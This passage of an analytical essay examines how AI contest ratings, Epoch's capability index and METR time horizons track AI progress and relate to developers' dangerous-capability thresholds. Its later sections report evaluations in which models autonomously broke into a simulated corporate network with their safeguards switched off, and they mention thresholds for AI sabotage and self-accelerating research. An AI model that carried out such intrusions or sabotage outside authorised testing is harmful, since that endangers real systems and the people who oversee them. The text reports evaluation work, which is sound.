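The algorithm division followed the next day, with 12 human finalists, five problems and seven hours to solve them. OpenAI's system solved all five for the full 8,300 points. The best human, competing as tour1st, scored 4,300.

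| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved by tour1st |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved by tour1st |
| C | 1,500 | Solved quickly | Nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved by tour1st |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Nobody solved it |

The entries for tour1st are inferred from the finalist's score, since only A, B and D add up to 4,300 points. tour1st therefore solved a problem that had held up the system for about three hours, but did not solve C, which the system solved quickly. After two hours, the system had 3,300 points and had made several failed attempts at D and E, while no human finalist had solved more than one problem.

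Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said on the contest's livestream that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything within an hour. Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the 2026 problems six months earlier. The system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that let it use more test-time compute, and it had no internet access. The Decoder does not report how much compute went into the seven-hour result that beat the finalists.

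### IOI 2026 and the results nobody announced

The IOI took place in Tashkent in August 2026, with nearly 400 contestants. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 points. NVIDIA ran its system during the contest, and it scored 535.4. The system followed the time, submission and internet rules for human contestants, but its entry was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

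NVIDIA had trained the model on solutions that another company's model had written for past contest problems. For each new problem, the system wrote 200 programs in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth, and submitted ten per round. Afterwards the team ran its standard method, which wrote 200 programs in every round, five times on the same problems.

| Result on the IOI 2026 problems | Score out of 600 |
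|---|---|
| *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, from an October paper | 600 |
| NVIDIA, live run | 535.4 |
| NVIDIA, five later runs | 495.0 to 545.8, average 521.7 |
| Best human contestant | 498.27 |
| *Beyond the Verdict*, expected score | 385.46 |
| Gold threshold | 361.12 |

The worst of the five later runs scored below Xu. The five scores spanned about 51 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 22. If so, the standard method would beat Xu's score in about six runs out of seven. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the system, because Xu's score was the highest of nearly 400 and probably included some luck.

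The perfect score comes from *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), which describes a workflow where separate AI sessions write, review and verify solutions. The paper appeared in October, two months after the contest. Unless the run took place during the contest, its score lacks the protection against contamination that NVIDIA's result has.

An AI system's score can depend on the source of its feedback. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tests a system that improves its programs using feedback from an AI judge. Its expected score rose from 240.49 to 385.46 after four rounds of improvement. With feedback from the online contest judge instead, and the same submission limit, the expected score reached 334.6.

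The Decoder had expected OpenAI to compete at IOI 2026, but the company does not appear to have announced a result. The 2026 ICPC World Finals were due to take place in Dubai from 15 to 20 November, and no AI result from them seemed to be public by early December. A company may have stayed away, or may have entered and not announced a poor result. A trend based only on announced results accounts for neither possibility.

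### Why a perfect record has no rating

Any competitor, human or AI, that has beaten every opponent it has met has no best-fitting rating. In Elo's model, the probability of its record is the product of the probabilities of its individual wins. Raising its rating raises each of these probabilities, so the product keeps growing towards 1 and never reaches a maximum.

The wins can still rule out low ratings. One lower bound is the rating at which a system would do this well only 5% of the time. If a system has beaten the best human in all n contests, the lower bound on its chance of winning each one is p = 0.05^(1/n). The rating formula converts this to a lead of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points over the best human.

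| Wins in a row against the best human | Lower bound on the rating lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | −512 |
| 5 | 34 |
| 10 | 183 |
| 20 | 317 |
| 100 | 607 |

After one win, the system might still be 500 points weaker than the person it beat. Proving a 1,000-point lead would take about 950 wins in a row. The IOI and the AtCoder finals take place once a year, while Minaiev described a large improvement within six months. A winning streak long enough to prove a large lead would therefore combine results from many systems.

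Beating a whole field is better evidence than beating one person, but the finishing order of a single contest is still weak evidence. If OpenAI's system had been exactly as strong as each of the 12 human finalists in July 2026, it would have had a 1 in 13 chance of coming first. The result is convincing because of the margin, which included two problems that no human solved. Ratings based on finishing places, like those on Codeforces, do not reflect that margin.

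A rating body can assign a rating to a perfect record by convention, as FIDE does with its notional 800 points. But the rating then reflects the convention, and a trend line through such ratings would flatten once a system began winning everything, even if it were still improving quickly. NVIDIA's repeated runs are more informative because one of them fell short of Xu's score, which allows a rough estimate of how often the method would win.

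Contest scores also have an upper limit. If two systems both score the maximum 600 at the IOI, their totals cannot show which is better, however many times they repeat the test. More contests against the same human field would not help if both systems always came first.

### What could still separate the best systems

Harder problems would restore some of the lost information. In July 2026, problems D and E each took OpenAI's system hours to solve, so a contest of such problems might have kept it from a perfect score. But most of the human finalists might then have solved nothing, leaving little basis for placing the systems' scores on a human scale. Organisers also have to find problems that the best systems can't solve but whose solutions the organisers can check.

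Systems that solve the same problems can be ranked by how quickly they solve them. AtCoder breaks ties by the time a contestant took to reach the final score, plus five minutes per wrong attempt. But more processors can shorten an AI system's time without any change to the model. A fair comparison would need a fixed computing budget, like the one CCRL sets for chess engines.

Organisers could compare how much computation systems need to reach a given score. NVIDIA's small model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, averaged 468 points on the IOI 2025 problems, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. NVIDIA's large model averaged 502 with the same number of submissions. A developer that can win a gold medal with much less computation has made progress, even if its place in the standings stays the same. Publishing scores at several computation limits would show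 this progress, and whether one system does better with little computation and another with a lot.

Open-ended problems have no known maximum score, so a system can keep improving after it has passed every human. Margins are hard to interpret, however, because a 9.5% lead, such as Psyho's in 2025, might take an hour of extra work to gain on one problem and a week on another. His estimate for 2026, given in days of further human work, is easier to understand. Organisers could measure that time directly by letting finalists continue after the contest until one matched the winning score. These problems still have a best possible answer, and gains may shrink as systems approach it.

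AI systems could also compete against each other on new problems, with equal computing budgets. As long as each system sometimes loses, their ratings would be finite. Organisers would also need to keep some entrants unchanged from year to year, like the human-written bots in StarSkirmish Bench. NVIDIA plans to release its IOI model with instructions for running it, which would make it a suitable reference. Comparing its results with the human scores of 2026 would link the new scale to human performance, and its results on later problems would show how far newer systems had surpassed it.

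## What programming ratings predict about other work

An OpenAI system beat all 12 human finalists in AtCoder's algorithm contest in July 2026. Few people need contest problems solved, so results like this matter mainly for what they imply about other work, such as maintaining a company's software or running research experiments. Contest problems have complete descriptions, short solutions and a set of tests, while most programming jobs involve a large body of existing code and requests that omit many details. A contest rating predicts success at such jobs only if the skills transfer, or if whatever improves contest performance also improves performance on the job.

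### OpenAI's comparison of contests and software tasks

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports results on two tests of more practical programming alongside the Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and people have checked them for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The model has to fix each problem by changing the project's code. OpenAI gave each model up to five tries at each problem and averaged the results over three trials. HackerRank Astra has 65 tasks, such as building features for web applications, that usually involve several files. OpenAI had used public tests to filter o1-ioi's attempts on Codeforces, but could not do this on Astra because it provides none.

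| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified, percentage points | HackerRank Astra, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 | +10.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 | +3.0 |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 | No result given |

Codeforces ratings and SWE-bench scores rose nearly in proportion. Over the first two steps, each percentage point gained on SWE-bench came with about 52 rating points. A forecaster who applied that ratio to o3's rating would have predicted a SWE-bench gain of 20 percentage points, close to the actual 22.8. The Astra results fit less well, because two similar rating gains came with very different gains on Astra. But each Astra task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so o1's lead over o1-preview is about two tasks and could easily be luck.

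The close match on SWE-bench is partly a coincidence. o3's Codeforces rating includes the benefit of choosing from more than a thousand programs per problem, but OpenAI used no special selection method on SWE-bench. o1-preview had no training in running code or editing files, so OpenAI had to run it inside a separate program that handled those steps. Later models may have gained on SWE-bench by using tools better, without reasoning any better.

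OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real software as well as contests. That is plausible, but each new model also had more training in general, so contest and software scores could have risen together even if practice on contest problems did nothing for software work. A better test would change only the contest training. OpenAI had a suitable model, o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming problems, but it gave no SWE-bench score for that model.

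### An index with tasks in place of opponents

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works much like a competitive rating, except that models face benchmarks instead of one another. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

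1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as Elo's. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided other models' scores connect those benchmarks. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets the level of the scale and the size of a point. A lead of 10 ECI points doesn't correspond to fixed odds, as a lead of 100 Elo points does, because each benchmark has its own slope.

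Fixed tasks remove one kind of pool drift. Human contestants improve, retire or start using AI, while a test problem from 2024 is the same in 2026. But a fixed problem can leak into training data, and developers can train their models on similar ones. It also stops being informative once every model solves it, and someone then has to write harder tasks, whereas opponents in a live pool often improve along with the competitor.

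Measuring how long tasks take people is becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people complete each task would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars.

A model's index score can also change without the model being retested, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as results come in. Meta's Muse Spark scores 152.6 in the data Epoch used on 1 September 2026 and 154.6 in another Epoch data set. The difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

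### Fourteen points a year or six

To measure the rate of improvement, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on release. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They rose by 6 points a year across the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

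The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4, which led the index for about a year. No model since has led for much more than three months. A line through only the nine models that followed GPT-4 rises by about 11 points a year. Epoch has a good reason to include GPT-4, since progress really was slow in the year after its release. But a forecaster who started the line in early 2024 would see a much smaller acceleration when reasoning models arrived.

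The acceleration may also be limited to some capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it in three measures that rely mostly on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

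Combining the index with the Codeforces ratings in earlier sections gives a rough test of how well contest gains track general ones:

| Step | Codeforces gain | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 450 | 7.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 415 | 6.9 |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro preview | 820 | 2.8 |
| V4-Pro preview to August 2026 version | 142 | 5.9 |

Contest ratings and general capability, as measured by ECI, both rose at every step, but the size of the rating gain was a poor guide to the size of the ECI gain. When V4-Pro's rating jumped 820 points, its ECI score rose less than half as much as it did with a 142-point rating gain a few months later. (The last row assumes that DeepSeek's September rating refers to the August version.) Differences in how developers calculated the ratings explain some of this mismatch, as does chance, since individual ECI scores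 have margins of error of roughly 2 points or more.

Contest ratings can also rank models from different companies in a different order than the ECI does. In DeepSeek's own test, V4-Pro was 38 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on Codeforces. On the ECI it is 7 points behind, which is about half a year of progress. Even this comparison probably overstates how general contest skill is, because the ECI includes programming benchmarks.

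### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to relate to work. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the model's 50% time horizon is h, the chance of success is

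1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This too is a rating in which tasks are the opponents, but their difficulty comes from human working time. If b were 1, doubling the time horizon would double the odds of success on every task, like gaining 120 Elo points.

The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons on these tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. From there, the seven-month trend would have led to about 7 hours by November 2026, and the four-month trend to about 32. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder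 tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in time horizons before 2025 may come from this easy stretch. It can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed it.

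Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's 2025 comparison found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks, although they were growing at similar rates. In November 2026 METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score work, but a 27-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do half of all 27-hour jobs.

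### Agents at work inside AI companies

OpenAI has looked at how its coding agents perform on its own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this performance as uneven, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the estimates:

| Estimated human time | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
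|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points. The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but the doubling time of about five months is not much longer than METR's 3.6 months. Agents were improving at real research tasks nearly as fast as on METR's tests, but from a much lower level.

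*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the company data with time horizons estimated from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

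The gap is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job that a model can take over. It does not make METR's measurements wrong, because METR's and OpenAI's figures measure different things. METR's tasks have a complete description and a definite test of success. OpenAI counts a task as completed only if nobody had to step in, and its task lengths are estimated, not measured. People may also step in to clarify a vague request, as they normally would with a colleague.

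OpenAI's agents did not always do better on work that resembled contest programming. They completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though writing code is much closer to what a programming contest tests. A contest rating would not have predicted this difference, which may come from the size of the existing code or from the need to meet several requirements at once.

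Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their own organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a similar test by a colleague that February, the AI failed every task. Meeting 65% of the requirements is not the same as completing 65% of the jobs, because a report with one serious error may need as much checking as a report written from scratch.

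### Trials with developers and researchers

None of these tests shows how much a person gains from using AI, which METR has tried to measure with controlled trials. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes that AI made them 19% slower. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

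OpenAI had announced o3's 2724 rating only a few months earlier. The developers mostly used other models, so we can't tell from the trial how o3 would have affected their work. But the trial does show that a model can do well on short, self-contained problems and still slow down experts who know their code thoroughly. Checking and correcting an AI's work takes time that contests don't measure.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, but the estimates probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not submit tasks they would have hated to do without it. These were probably the tasks on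 which AI helped most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task, which was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

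The two models are 7.5 points apart on Epoch's index, and people worked faster with the higher-scoring one. But the trial was a pilot with a single task, and running time is as easy to measure as a contest score. The trial also compared two AI models with each other, so it does not show how using either one compares with working alone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at research as a whole. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this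 explanation.

Epoch's public data provide a check on the speed-up. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 ECI points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and then by about 22 a year until June 2026. That is 1.7 times as fast, which fits METR's estimate. But Anthropic started the second period about 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, so part of the gain was catching up. The highest score across all companies kept rising at about 14 points a year. If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the effect was not visible in that overall trend by June.

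### Forecasts of contest rank

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's first reasoning model had ranked around one-millionth in the world in competitive programming, a later one around 10,000th and o3 175th. He said an internal model was already at about 50th, and he thought OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year.

Whether that happened depends on the contest. OpenAI's system beat every human team at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, but it did not beat the finalists in AtCoder's algorithm division until July 2026, seven months after Altman's date. Altman was probably using Codeforces ratings, and the best published figures there are still short of first place. DeepSeek's model, at 3471 in September 2026, would rank in the human top ten, where the leader had 3856.

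The forecast was good, considering how far o3 was from the top, but ranks made the remaining distance look smaller than it was. o3 was 1,051 rating points ahead of o1 and still 1,132 behind the top-ranked human, although moving from 10,000th to 175th sounds like a bigger step than moving from 175th to first. Many contestants are near the middle of the scale, so a modest improvement can take a model past thousands of people, while several hundred points may separate a handful of people near the top.

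Rating trends would have given dates 16 months apart, depending on the starting model. At 111 points a month, the average rate from GPT-4 to o3, a model would have made up the 1,132 points by October 2025. At 44 points a month, the average from AlphaCode to o3, it would have done so by February 2027. The ICPC win came a month before the earlier date, and the AtCoder win fell between the two. The trend could therefore be used to predict that AI would reach the top within a few years, but not to determine whether Altman's deadline was realistic.

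### Half a century in chess, a few years in programming

AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to better than any human. In contest programming, AlphaCode was near the middle of the Codeforces field in February 2022, and AI came first at the ICPC three and a half years later. AlphaCode was already well above a beginner, so the comparable starting point in chess is around 1966, when a program first played like an average tournament player. Chess programs took another 40 years to become better than any human, roughly ten times as long as the interval in contest programming.

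Faster growth in computing power explains some of the difference. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. If the computation used to train language models quadruples every year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. That alone would make progress about four times as fast if both skills need a similar number of tenfold increases.

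Chess programmers also had to build most of their programs' knowledge by hand. Language models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including programs and explanations of contest problems, before anyone trained them to compete. Developers could then use reinforcement learning on problems with automatic tests. They also had much more money to work with, because they could sell the same models for other purposes, whereas few people would pay for a better chess program.

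The comparison also depends on the starting date. Researchers have been trying to get computers to write programs since the early decades of computing, and for most of that time the results were too poor for any human contest. If we count from those early efforts, programming took longer than chess. The short crossing time for programming covers only the last stage, when the methods and computers were already powerful, whereas the first complete chess program played at beginner level on the computers of 1957.

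Contest programming is a better guide than chess to how quickly AI will improve at a skill it is only now learning at a beginner's level, if attempts take few resources and a computer can check them. Optimising code and proving theorems with a proof checker meet those conditions. Choosing a research direction does not, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree. Neither chess nor programming contests can show how quickly AI will improve at that kind of work, since both have an exact rule for deciding who won.

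AI systems can keep improving after they reach the level of the best humans. AI Impacts counted at least 14 more years of improvement in chess after programs had passed every human player. Those gains appeared in games between engines. In software and research, comparable gains would have to appear in the results of the work, such as faster programs or successful experiments.

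## Ratings and dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers have published policies that call for stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. Developers define these thresholds by the harm a model could help someone do. A threshold set at a rating, such as 3500 on Codeforces, would be simple to state and fairly easy for others to check, but it is a poor substitute for a definition based on harm.

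### How developers define the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches a Critical one. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal", or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help.

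Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) is similar. One threshold applies to models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another applies to models that could replace the few specialists whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* also describes harms that a model could make more likely.

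Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses a competitive rating in its thresholds. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know who is using the model, what they are trying to do and how far they would get without it. A rating indicates only which opponents the model tends to beat. Two models could both be rated 3400 on Codeforces even if only one of them could guide a novice through biology laboratory work.

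Some thresholds also depend on where a developer uses the model. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. A model could be over this threshold when used inside an AI company and well under it when used as a homework helper, even though its rating is the same.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests OpenAI will use. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A fixed rating would be easier to apply, but someone would still have to judge which rating corresponds to the dangerous act.

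### Thresholds for the speed of research

The thresholds for AI research are the most similar to ratings, because they depend partly on how fast models improve. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is for AI to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3.

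That step was worth 1,051 points on Codeforces, but a generation can't be defined by Codeforces points. DeepSeek's models later gained 820 points in one step, yet they gained less on Epoch AI's index than o3 had gained over o1. Also, a model rated 3471 would pass the top-ranked human with another 385 points, and results against people would soon stop showing improvement.

A developer's models cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also cross it if capabilities improve at twice the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain.

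On a rating scale, a doubling in the rate of progress is a ratio between two slopes, so the arbitrary zero point and the size of a point cancel out. This is an advantage over a threshold set at a single rating. But the ratio is only right if a point represents the same amount of progress all along the scale. If the upper part of the scale is stretched by a quarter, a true speed-up of 1.6 times will look like a doubling.

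Anthropic's own figures were much closer to the threshold of 2 than that. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. Stretching the upper part of the scale by only 2% would have moved the result past 2. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

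In November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A good reason not to wait for measurements is that the research behind a model is over by the time anyone can test it. A rating would have the same delay. But outsiders cannot check forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the ones it had seen.

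### One generation of models on two tests

In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved every problem in AtCoder's algorithm division using a model comparable to GPT-5.6, The Decoder reported. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later gave a hacking test to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same generation.

Zero Energy is a test in which a model has to break into a simulated company network without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A technical fault prevented GPT-6 Astra from completing one other run.

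*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks, but not into this one. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the public could do with the models.

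Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, no security team was watching it, and the models had no internet access. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, but it did not give them login details. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

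These differences mean we can't say that one system won the contest and then failed the hacking test. The AtCoder system had extra software around a model that was only comparable to GPT-5.6. Even so, it already had full marks, so GPT-6 Astra could at best have tied it in the same contest. Astra might have finished sooner, but its score could not have shown that it was now able to break into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into.

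A harder contest might have separated the two generations, but the size of the gap would have depended on which problems it used. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several sets of hacking tasks. The table adds the AISI result and converts each change in success rate into rating points, treating each set of tasks as a single opponent of fixed strength.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Equivalent rating gain |
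|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% | 408 |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% | 154 |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% | 198 |
| FrontierCyber, elite tasks | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 236 |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs | No finite value |

Even within hacking, the gain from the same step between models ranged from about 150 to 400 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also did no worse on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to what it could do. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the model seemed better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. A contest in writing correct programs tests neither ability directly and gives no information about the difference between them.

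Zero Energy may now have a ceiling effect too. By the calculation used for winning streaks in the section on live contests, 11 successes in 11 runs support a success rate of at least 76%, and 12 in 12 at least 78%. These results are too close to tell the two models apart, but the models differ clearly in time and cost. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

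Partial credit can help with the opposite problem, when every model fails. The AI Security Institute's earlier, easier network required 32 steps. The institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting only complete break-ins would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

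### Hacking contests

In capture-the-flag contests, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text called flags. These contests are closer to the cybersecurity thresholds than programming contests are, and they also rank AI systems against people. In 2025, Palisade Research entered AI teams in two of them. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one contest and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other.

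We could turn those places into ratings. If the other teams in a contest were equally strong, finishing ahead of 95% of them would imply a rating lead of 511 points, and finishing ahead of 90% would imply a lead of 382. But the teams were not equally strong, and a large public contest attracts many beginners, so we cannot compare the two leads without knowing who took part.

These contests also leave out part of what makes an attack dangerous. Organisers plant a flaw in every system and make sure it can be found, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns new attacks on hardened targets. A high ranking is good evidence that a model has many of the necessary skills, but a middling ranking is weaker evidence of safety because a team may have lost points on puzzles that have little to do with attacking a real company.

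### What a measurement error costs in time

If a developer did tie a safety rule to a rating, errors in the rating would make the rule take effect too early or too late. Published Codeforces ratings rose 731 points in the 14 months between o3 and Gemini 3 Deep Think, or about 52 a month. The table uses this rate to convert some of the differences that Zheng and colleagues reported into months of apparent progress.

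| Source of the difference | Points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions, largest case | 394 | 7.5 |
| Order of submissions, DeepSeek v3.1's average with nine programs per problem | 70 | 1.3 |
| Repeated runs, largest case | 349 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek's revision of R1's rating | 499 | 9.6 |

The 394-point difference comes from one model in one contest, so an error of seven months would be unusual for a rating based on many contests. The rate of 52 points a month is also doubtful, because OpenAI and Google used different methods. If Google's one-attempt rule would have lowered o3's rating by 700 points, as estimated earlier, the real rate was about 100 points a month, and the 394-point difference equals about four months instead of seven.

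Converting rating points into time stops making sense near the top of the scale. The leading published rating rose by only 16 points in the seven months after Deep Think's rating was published. At that rate, 394 points would represent 14 years of progress.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every run of Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run when AISI tested it in mid-November, about four months after Sol's release. An alarm that went off seven months late would have missed the entire change.

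A developer can allow for random error by testing models early. Suppose it wants to examine every model whose true rating is 3000 or more, and its ratings have a standard error of 110 points, the figure estimated earlier for an average over 14 contests. To have a 95% chance of catching a model whose true rating is exactly 3000, it would have to examine every model with a measured rating above about 2820. That brings the tests forward by three and a half months. The margin does not protect against an error that affects every contest in the same direction, such as one caused by a rule that allows too few attempts.

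### The dispute over limiting perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on AI capability that would rely heavily on one number. The number was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, called pretraining. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

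Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

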